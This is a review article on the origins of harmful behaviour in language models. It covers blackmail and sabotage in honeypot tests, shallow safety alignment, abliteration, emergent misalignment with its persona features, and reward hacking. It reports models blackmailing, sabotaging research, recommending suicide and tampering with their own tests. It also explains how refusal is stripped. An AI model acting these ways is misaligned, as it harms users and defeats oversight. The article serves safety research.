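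A test of this idea changed only the AI's name in a scenario that gives the AI an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was named Claude than when it had one of several randomly chosen names. Some of the safety training must therefore have been tied to the Claude character and had less effect when the model played someone else. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, and the test can't show why.

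Later models still show a related split. After further training on Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and principles the company wants Claude to have, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. Claude Opus 4.5 did this too.

More training of the same kind would probably not have eliminated the misbehaviour. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early.

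A more direct test of coverage used reinforcement learning. Most of the original exercises consisted of a harmful request or an attempted jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the users' messages and added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were not useful for the tasks, and a human was always present in the conversation. Even so, a model trained on a mixture that included these altered exercises improved faster on honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. The difference was small but significant, and either the tools or the system prompts could be responsible, because both changed together.

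The case against the other two explanations is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small model with reinforcement learning, and all of them became better behaved, including the one with no special preparation. If the rewards had been reinforcing blackmail, it should have become more common. But the training used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so the result is good evidence that the safety rewards weren't at fault and very weak evidence about training on coding or other skills.

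Outside Anthropic, Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap in open-weight models. He used 144 simulated tasks, most of which involve a legitimate request that a hasty agent could carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. A safe agent would check the medical records first. All 19 open-weight models he tested scored poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of looking for more information.

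Refusal would not have fixed this. In another task, a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be one of the least safe responses. A developer who measures safety by refusals could therefore miss the problem, and restoring refusal in a model that had lost it would not solve the problem.

### Examples that give reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour by training it on examples of good behaviour. They generated thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, had Claude respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. This training lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

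The researchers then generated the answers with added instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. In the resulting transcripts, the model still did the right thing, but it now also discussed its values and obligations.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
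|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The results were similar when every set of honeypot transcripts had 8,000 examples, so more data alone didn't explain the effect of the reasoning. Once the answers were good, nearly tripling the text still lowered the rate from about 3% to about 1%.

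In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma, such as a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a rule, and the assistant only gives advice, without taking actions or using tools. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the largest honeypot dataset, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better than the honeypot-trained models on a broader automated assessment of behaviour.

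Most of the benefit depended on the last step in writing the answers, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its response. Without that step the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions made no clear difference (2%).

A dataset with no tools in it corrected Claude 4's misbehaviour, which complicates the explanation that the model misbehaved because its safety training also had no tools. Perhaps the model needed to learn principles that it could apply to unfamiliar situations, and examples with tools were only one way to teach them. Coverage would then depend on what a model can generalise from its examples as well as on the situations they describe.

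A model can also score well because its training was too close to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the honeypots and reached a blackmail rate near zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5 was trained on the same scenarios, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere than the scores of later models are.

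### Whether the cure reveals the cause

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the pretraining prior itself. They took a base model and continued its training on documents written by language models. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were openly fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The model then had a small amount of ordinary chat training. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (These figures aren't comparable with the 22% and 3% above, which come from a finished model and an average of three tests.)

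None of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions, for example how it set boundaries or handled criticism. The researchers don't know whether this emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect. The result fits *Alignment Pretraining*, where text about well-behaved AI also had a lasting effect.

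Anthropic publicly drew the stronger conclusion that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that explanation to a wider audience.

But the experiment added new documents without removing the old ones, so its result doesn't show that the old ones caused the blackmail. Training on many stories about admirable AIs might suppress blackmail whatever caused it. The forum post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes this objection. "Hyperstition" is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The post offers two other explanations that fit the same data. The model might have learned blackmail from stories about people, then played the role of a disgruntled employee and followed the scenario's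 heavy hints. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power.

One reader replied that the experiment is still evidence, because it shows that text like that used in pretraining affects behaviour even after chat training. That makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that stories about evil AI in particular are the cause.

The comparison model blackmailed people 65% of the time, even though it had only pretraining and a little chat training, without the long reinforcement learning of a finished Claude. So a drive acquired in reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the behaviour, although it could still have added to it in Claude 4. The figure doesn't show whether the behaviour came from stories about treacherous computers or stories about treacherous people, because the model was trained on both.

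To separate the effect of stories about evil AI from the effect of stories about human blackmail, someone would have to train matched models from scratch, one without the first kind of story and one without the second. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from the training data, but their models were much smaller and were tested on two-choice questions. The evidence supports the claim that the blackmail came mostly from pretraining and that safety training failed to remove it, but we can only guess which documents it came from until someone runs the larger experiment.

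### How far into an answer safety training reaches

Llama-2-7B-Chat begins its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" about 96% of the time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety training had changed much beyond those opening words.

They assembled 330 harmful requests and a harmful answer to each. The chat model and the base model it came from both read the same request and the same answer up to a given point, and each assigned a probability to every token that might come next. The researchers compared these probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

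D(k) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over all possible tokens v

Here p(v) is the probability the chat model gives to token v at position k of the answer, and q(v) is the probability the base model gives it. D(k) is 0 if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge.

Suppose, with invented numbers and only two possible tokens, that the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 10% and the chat model gives it 95%. Then

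D(1) = 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 2.0

If a later token has a probability of 60% in one model and 65% in the other, the divergence there is only about 0.005. Safety training would then have changed the opening a great deal but hardly affected the later token.

Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of the harmful answers than over the rest, in both Llama 2 and Gemma, Google's open-weight model. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

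Safety training only has to make the opening words of a refusal likely, a shortcut that works because of what the model learned in pretraining. When researchers made a Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who write those words rarely go on to help.

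Standard training methods teach the model little beyond opening its answer with a refusal. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model receives scores only for what it writes, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful text that a low score would discourage. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. Later tokens follow so predictably from earlier ones that they produce only small gradients, the signals used to adjust the model's parameters, so most of the learning happens at the start of the answer.

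Predictability might also explain part of the low divergence, because any two competent models will tend to agree on the next word halfway through a set of instructions. It can't explain all of it, because Qi and colleagues raised the divergence on the same text. They gave Llama 2 further training that included 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The new model differed from the base model much further into the answers and gave fewer harmful responses in three kinds of adversarial test. Its score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

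Developers may be able to make safety training affect more of a response using the data they already have. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO training suppressed unsafe answers more strongly at almost every token position when the data was presented in a planned order. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

A model with shallow safety training can apparently still detect that an answer is harmful while writing it, much as fine-tuned models can identify a request as harmful and fulfil it anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into partly written answers, then read the model's activations at those tokens. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart from these activations as the answers got longer.

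Most of the evidence on depth comes from small open-weight models, because measuring the divergence requires the base model's probabilities, which companies rarely release for their best models. As recently as October 2026, *ShallowDefend* described shallowness as a known property of current models, but it cited Qi and colleagues for this.

If safety training changed only the first few words of a model's answers, a model that no longer opens with a refusal will write the rest much as its base model would have. If the training also changed later words, more of its effect may survive. This applies to harm that a user requests. A model that blackmails somebody in the middle of an office task had no harmful request to refuse, so we can learn little about that behavior from how far its answers to harmful requests diverge from its base model's.

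### Preference training that made models less safe

Training on human preferences makes a model safer only if people prefer the safer answer. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested the effect of training on a general-purpose dataset. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic collection on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, then trained with either PPO or DPO.

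The share of stereotyped statements the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Their accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25% on average, and they leaked private information 12% more, mostly because of PPO and DPO. Toxicity barely changed. The models improved only on ethics. They failed to recognise 56.8% of wrongful actions before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

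Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness examples taught the models to agree with users and go along with their latest request. The same habit might explain the improvement in ethics. In the bias test, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement, and "yes" counted as bias. In the ethics test, it had to say whether an action was against human morality, and "yes" was always correct because every action was wrong. A model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would have shown whether the models had learned anything about morality.

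An automated rater judged 5.7% of the preferred responses highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred responses, so it made the models somewhat more toxic. Later training, which compared these responses with the rejected ones, reduced toxicity by about as much. These models are small and old, but preferred answers can be unsafe whatever the model's size.

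Olmo 3, whose intermediate versions are published, is a more recent example. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of its 7-billion-parameter versions on two collections of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models reason before answering. The figures are the percentages of final answers that a grading model judged unsafe.

| Version | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
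|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Final, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but the finished Instruct model still gave about twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as it had after supervised fine-tuning.

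This seems to contradict the developers' own figures, in which the Think model's safety score rose with DPO. Both results could be right, since the tests differ and that rise was only about two points, but it means that whether DPO made Olmo safer depends on the benchmark. Latif and colleagues generated only one response per prompt. They also had to prompt the base model differently from the others, so its rates are the least certain in the table.

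DPO may have this effect because few of its prompts were about safety, and the rest mostly rewarded good answers. If the stronger model that wrote the preferred responses for the Think model was also more willing to answer borderline requests, the preference pairs would have taught the Think model to comply. This is speculation about Olmo 3, but researchers have traced harmful compliance in its predecessor, OLMo 2, to particular preference data.

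The developers still had a good reason to keep the DPO stage. Ettinger and colleagues tried starting reinforcement learning from both the DPO model and the earlier fine-tuned model, and the DPO model was consistently the better starting point overall.

Reasoning itself may partly explain the higher rates for the Think models. Latif and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their parameters. The unsafe rate was higher with reasoning on at all four sizes. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, it was 40.8% with reasoning and 31.7% without. However, Olmo's Instruct and Think branches also differed in their data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

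Differences between models can also appear only after preference training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers gave copies of an early version of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model different text for their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the copy that had read safety-related text refused harmful requests about as often as the others. After DPO reduced refusal, that copy retained more of it than most of the others, with an advantage of 9.1 percentage points.

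The advantage shrank to about half a point when the researchers started from a later version of the model. The added text came to about 1% of the early version's 49 billion pretraining tokens, but little more than 0.01% of the later version's roughly 4 trillion. The later model also refused almost everything on one test, which left little room for a difference.

### Elasticity

Models may naturally return to what they learned first if pretraining uses thousands of times as much text as safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) calls this elasticity. It defines an aligned model as elastic if a simple procedure and a dataset much smaller than the one used to align it can bring it back close to its earlier behaviour.

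Ji and colleagues' theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a dataset well can also store it in fewer bits. If a model has learned a large dataset (pretraining) and a small one (safety training), and then learns a little of something else, its compression of both gets worse by amounts inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large, the model's fit to the safety data gets worse about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

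In the first experiment, the researchers saved versions of a model at successive points in fine-tuning and collected responses from each. They then trained the earlier version on the later one's responses, and the later version on the earlier one's. In every comparison, the later version learned the earlier one's responses more easily, as measured by the training loss (the model's prediction error). The gap was sometimes clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and sometimes almost nothing, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later version's responses may also have been harder for any model to predict, which would produce the same result.

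The second experiment used film reviews. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews scored as more positive at first, but their scores dropped faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed. The same thing happened with safe and unsafe conversations. A higher starting point could explain the faster drop, but not why the models with more positive training finished below the others. The effect also grew with model size, up to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining.

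This may not be a general law. The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge they haven't verified. It also describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. In the film-review experiment, the second round of training deliberately pushed the model the opposite way, so the result shows how quickly opposing data can undo earlier training but isn't evidence that models drift back by themselves.

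Plaut tested a gentler kind of further training. He first trained four models to act more safely as agents, then trained them to be more helpful. To calculate how much of the safety survived, he compared them with models that had only one kind of training:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

If a model trained only on helpfulness scored 1.0, one trained only on safety scored 2.0, and one trained on both in turn scored 1.84, persistence would be 0.84, meaning that 84% of the gain remained. These scores are invented, but 0.84 was his actual average result. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of their documents and reasoned examples lasted through reinforcement learning, and Tice and colleagues withdrew an early claim that their models were returning to their base rates.

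Refusal in chats seems to be less durable than the safe behaviour in Plaut's tasks. Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal in most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour overlapped in his tasks, so training for one didn't have to undo the other. But training for helpfulness discourages refusal. So how long safety training lasts may depend more on whether the next round of training conflicts with it than on its size relative to pretraining.

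If elasticity held in general, harmful outputs would be easier to trace, because any harm that appeared after a model lost its safety training would come from pretraining. But Ji and colleagues scored how positive or safe the models' responses were and didn't measure how closely the altered models matched the original base models in these tests. A model that turns hostile after training on hostile text may have returned to its old behaviour or learned something new.

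## Harm added by fine-tuning or editing the model

Most tests of a model that no longer refuses count only the harmful requests it answers, which makes it hard to tell old behaviour that has returned from new behaviour. To find changes other than the loss of refusal, researchers need tasks in which refusal never comes up.

### Stock forecasts from models without refusal

Many open-weight models shared as "uncensored" were made by abliteration, a parameter edit that supposedly removes refusal and changes nothing else. Fafuła (2026) tested that claim in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* by having each model play the research director of an investment fund. The model read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate about a company, then predicted whether the company's shares would go up or down.

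Fafuła tested Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each as released and as edited. Each of the four models answered five times per week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, making 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. None of the models ever refused. Weekly share price movements are nearly random, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model reflects inclination more than skill.

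The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. A rising market can't explain the difference, because both versions received the same evidence. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen). Fafuła had registered this prediction before collecting the data.

Editing raised Qwen's average self-reported confidence by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Gemma's by 0.008. The Gemma change is tiny, but chance would not easily produce it. When the models had to argue against their own decisions, both edited versions used fewer words expressing uncertainty than the originals, but Fafuła chose the list of such words only after the run.

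The study shows only that the edited models differ from the originals in more than refusal. Optimism about Polish shares is not harm, and nothing in the study suggests that the edited models became hostile or deceptive.

Fafuła calls the shift collateral damage. He argues that the original models never refused this task, so refusal can't have been hiding a more optimistic stance. But assistant training may also teach a model caution in ordinary judgements, and the edit may have weakened that caution along with refusal. The study lacks two controls that would help to settle this. One is running the same task on the pretrained base models. The other is making an edit of the same size in a random direction, which would show whether any edit makes a model more optimistic. The study also covers only one task, in Polish, and one person made both edited models by a procedure that is not fully public.

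Two results from Fafuła's pilot turned out to be wrong. The pilot compared an original and an edited model that had been compressed with different software. Low-confidence answers disappeared after the edit, suggesting that it had removed doubt. With uncompressed models, the share of Gemma's answers with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30% after the edit. Models in the pilot also changed their prediction between repeated answers in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the clean data.

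The other error came from a chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the exact text a model receives. The edited Gemma came with an outdated template that wrapped the system prompt in stray brackets and turned its line breaks into visible codes, so the two versions received different prompts. Fafuła noticed by checking token counts, threw out the run and collected all 5,400 decisions again. People who download an altered model and compare it with the original could easily make either mistake and attribute the resulting difference to the loss of refusal.

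### More toxic answers after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change what a model writes when it does answer. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared base models, the assistants that developers had made from them, and the same assistants after further training on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abuse, and had a classifier label the responses. These are the percentages it labelled toxic:

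| Model | Base model | Assistant | Assistant after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 returned most of the way to their base models' rates, as if fine-tuning had undone the developer's work. But the older Gemma's rate ended up well above its base model's. Reverting to what it learned in pretraining can't explain the excess, although a single training run might have produced it by chance.

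Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular models that other people had altered. An uncensored Llama 2 gave toxic responses 10% of the time, slightly more than its base model. An abliterated Gemma 2 did so only 0.8% of the time, almost the same rate as the original assistant. The two started from different models, so the comparison doesn't show which method of removing refusals has worse side effects. The results suggest, though, that a model labeled uncensored can give toxic responses about as rarely as before.

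Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the decision to answer from the content of the answer. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on ordinary instructions, after removing anything related to safety, and then sent them 440 harmful requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case. (As Cao and colleagues' probes showed, such a model may still register the requests as harmful.)

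The researchers also scored the toxicity of the answers the models did give to requests for hate speech. Average and maximum toxicity both rose for Mistral. The average changed much less for Llama, even though Llama had also become more compliant.

The Mistral result may mean that the model now writes more harmful answers to requests it already answered, or that it now answers the worst requests, which it used to refuse. Comparing answers on just the requests that both versions answered would distinguish these explanations.

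Results also varied noticeably with the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The researchers trained each model five times on the same data, changing only the seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama's compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82%. Someone who trained only once per dataset could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the data.

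The data does matter, though. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the training questions, compliance rose far less than with the human-written answers. The process of fine-tuning therefore can't account for most of the damage, which seems to come from something in the content or style of the human-written answers that was new to the model.

### A model trained to answer everything

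OpenAI has a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which it trained without refusals and then rewarded for answering every query. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), its researchers tested this version on 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted the responses that showed malice or promoted something illegal or unethical.

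The helpful-only model gave such responses 7% of the time. In about half of these, a user asked how to handle a problem in their life and the model recommended suicide. The users hadn't asked for this harm, so the absence of refusal can't explain it. The researchers think it spread from the training, which had rewarded the model for supplying cruel insults and instructions for self-harm when users asked for them.

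The process that produced a model without refusal may also have taught it to volunteer harm. Testing a base model on the same questions would give firmer evidence, since the base model might show the same tendency. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data then raised the rate of harmful responses to as much as three times its original level, mostly by adding more responses of the same kinds as before.

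### Emergent misalignment

The most studied case of added harm is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with security vulnerabilities. In response to questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model generated text that advocated enslaving humans and recommended crimes.

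A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 20% figure is therefore partly a result of which questions were chosen.

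Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment. In the other dataset, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Training on this dataset largely eliminated the broad misalignment. The vulnerable code alone therefore doesn't explain the misalignment, and the intentions that the conversation implies the assistant has seem to matter.

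The second control, the educational version of the insecure code, can also produce misaligned answers. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the two datasets separately, the ordinary insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%.

Emergent misalignment and loss of refusal can occur separately, though they are easy to confuse. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and abuse. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

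Some kinds of misbehaviour were already common before fine-tuning, so the researchers measured each increase as a share of the room left for one:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 10% of answers before fine-tuning and 55% afterwards, to take invented figures, the shift is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. These are the averages over all 13 datasets:

| Model | Shift in misbehaviour | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
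|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 |

After fine-tuning, the Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often but also misbehaved a good deal more. A developer who checked only whether the models still refused would have missed the increase in misbehavior.

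The two newest models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, changed least, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method may not have reached enough of it. Gemma 4's average shift was low, but it shifted by 0.425 in deception. At the other extreme, Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be due to reduced ability. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

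### An old character or a new behaviour

The persona account is one explanation of why fine-tuning a model on bad code can make it praise tyrants. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to write as many different characters, including villains and cynics. Acting as one of them makes bad code or bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such examples strengthens that character, including its other habits.

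On the rival account, fine-tuning creates the broad behaviour as a by-product, because some of the parameters it adjusts to produce bad answers in one subject also affect answers in others.

If the persona account is right, researchers should be able to find the character inside a model before the harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening it in that model should produce misbehaviour without any fine-tuning, and blocking it during fine-tuning should stop the misbehaviour from spreading. Bad data on different subjects should strengthen the same character. Under the by-product account, blocking an existing pattern shouldn't help much, because training can produce the misbehaviour in another way, and the misbehaviour should depend heavily on the data.

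OpenAI's work on internal features was the first strong evidence for the persona account. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects.

The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

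Reinforcement learning had the same effect as written examples. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in a single subject, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, with much less information than a written answer, so rewards alone seem unlikely to have specified a whole new personality. In its reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

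However, amplifying a feature shows only that it can cause misbehaviour. Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning depends on such a feature by blocking it during training. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had a Qwen model read identical answers after being told that the speaker was either reckless or careful. The difference in activations gave him a small set of directions for a reckless character.

Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

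With the directions blocked, the model did not learn the narrow task of giving bad advice. If it had, this result would be close to decisive. Perhaps the intervention stopped the model from portraying any bad character at all, in which case there was no bad behaviour to spread. Blocking the same directions after fine-tuning, rather than during it, removed about a third of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model's behaviour may also depend on something else.

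In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled a small set of parameters before fine-tuning. The model still learned the narrow bad behaviour but spread it less to other subjects. In most cases, disabling parameters identified using one subject also reduced the spread from another. This suggests that the broad behaviour depends on a shared mechanism that exists before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the mechanism represents a character.

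### Whether the character comes from pretraining

Nadaf found his directions in a finished assistant, so they could come from either pretraining or assistant training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text behind such features in four open-weight models. Among a million web documents, many of those that activated the features most strongly were about villains, domination and manipulation. Amplifying one of these features in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

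The documents came from a public collection that only resembles the models' training data. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, which mostly made the models incoherent. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time in Gemma 3, with most answers still coherent. Training on questions and answers based on random documents produced misaligned answers about 4% of the time. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role rather than teaching a new one.

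It was unclear whether the training data's question-and-answer format or its machine-written style caused broad misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that points to the format. Models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on chemistry answers that people had written on a public question-and-answer site. The worst-rated answers caused more misalignment than the best-rated ones, but even the best-rated answers caused some, so bad intent in the data can't be the whole explanation.

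Another possibility is that the model loses its assistant training, with no special character involved. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) interprets emergent misalignment this way, as a return to the base model. He measured the probability that three versions of a Qwen coding model assigned to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous people. The base model and the model fine-tuned on insecure code assigned it similar probabilities, while the original assistant assigned it a much lower one.

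The harmful behavior of misaligned models does not seem to come entirely from their base models. If it did, the two should behave alike question by question, but Zhang and colleagues found that their harmlessness scores mostly differed. The correlation across questions was only about 0.3, so the base model's scores account for roughly 9% (0.3²) of the variation in the misaligned model's scores.

OpenAI's helpful-only model also counts against Giordani's explanation. It had no refusal training to lose, yet fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o. (It had still learned to act as a helpful assistant, so it may have had some good behaviour to lose.)

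If the persona account assumes a single villainous character, it also has trouble explaining why models misbehave in different ways. In OpenAI's tests, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned wanting control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues likewise found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved differently. Several characters could explain these differences, as could a larger contribution from the fine-tuning data.

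On balance, the evidence suggests that harmful fine-tuning strengthens a character already present in the model. Fine-tuning is still a source of harm, because the same models rarely or never gave such answers without it. Pretraining may also be a source, but that is less certain. Even the model in *Alignment Pretraining* that was trained on almost no text about AI developed emergent misalignment, so if pretraining supplies the character, stories about bad people may be enough to do it.

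### Learning to cheat

This kind of spread can occur without anyone choosing bad examples. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded to collect the reward without doing the task. OpenAI's researchers studied a version of o3-mini that learned to tamper with the tests meant to check its code. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time. A comparison model trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat.

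The cheating model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But it was more likely to claim to have answers that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating showed the same two changes and also made up more facts.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat during the kind of reinforcement learning companies use to build the models they release can start to misbehave in other ways too. Domingues and colleagues count this among the known cases of emergent misalignment. A harmful tendency can therefore enter a model by accident during the developer's own training, even when the data contains no harmful text and the model has not stopped refusing harmful requests.

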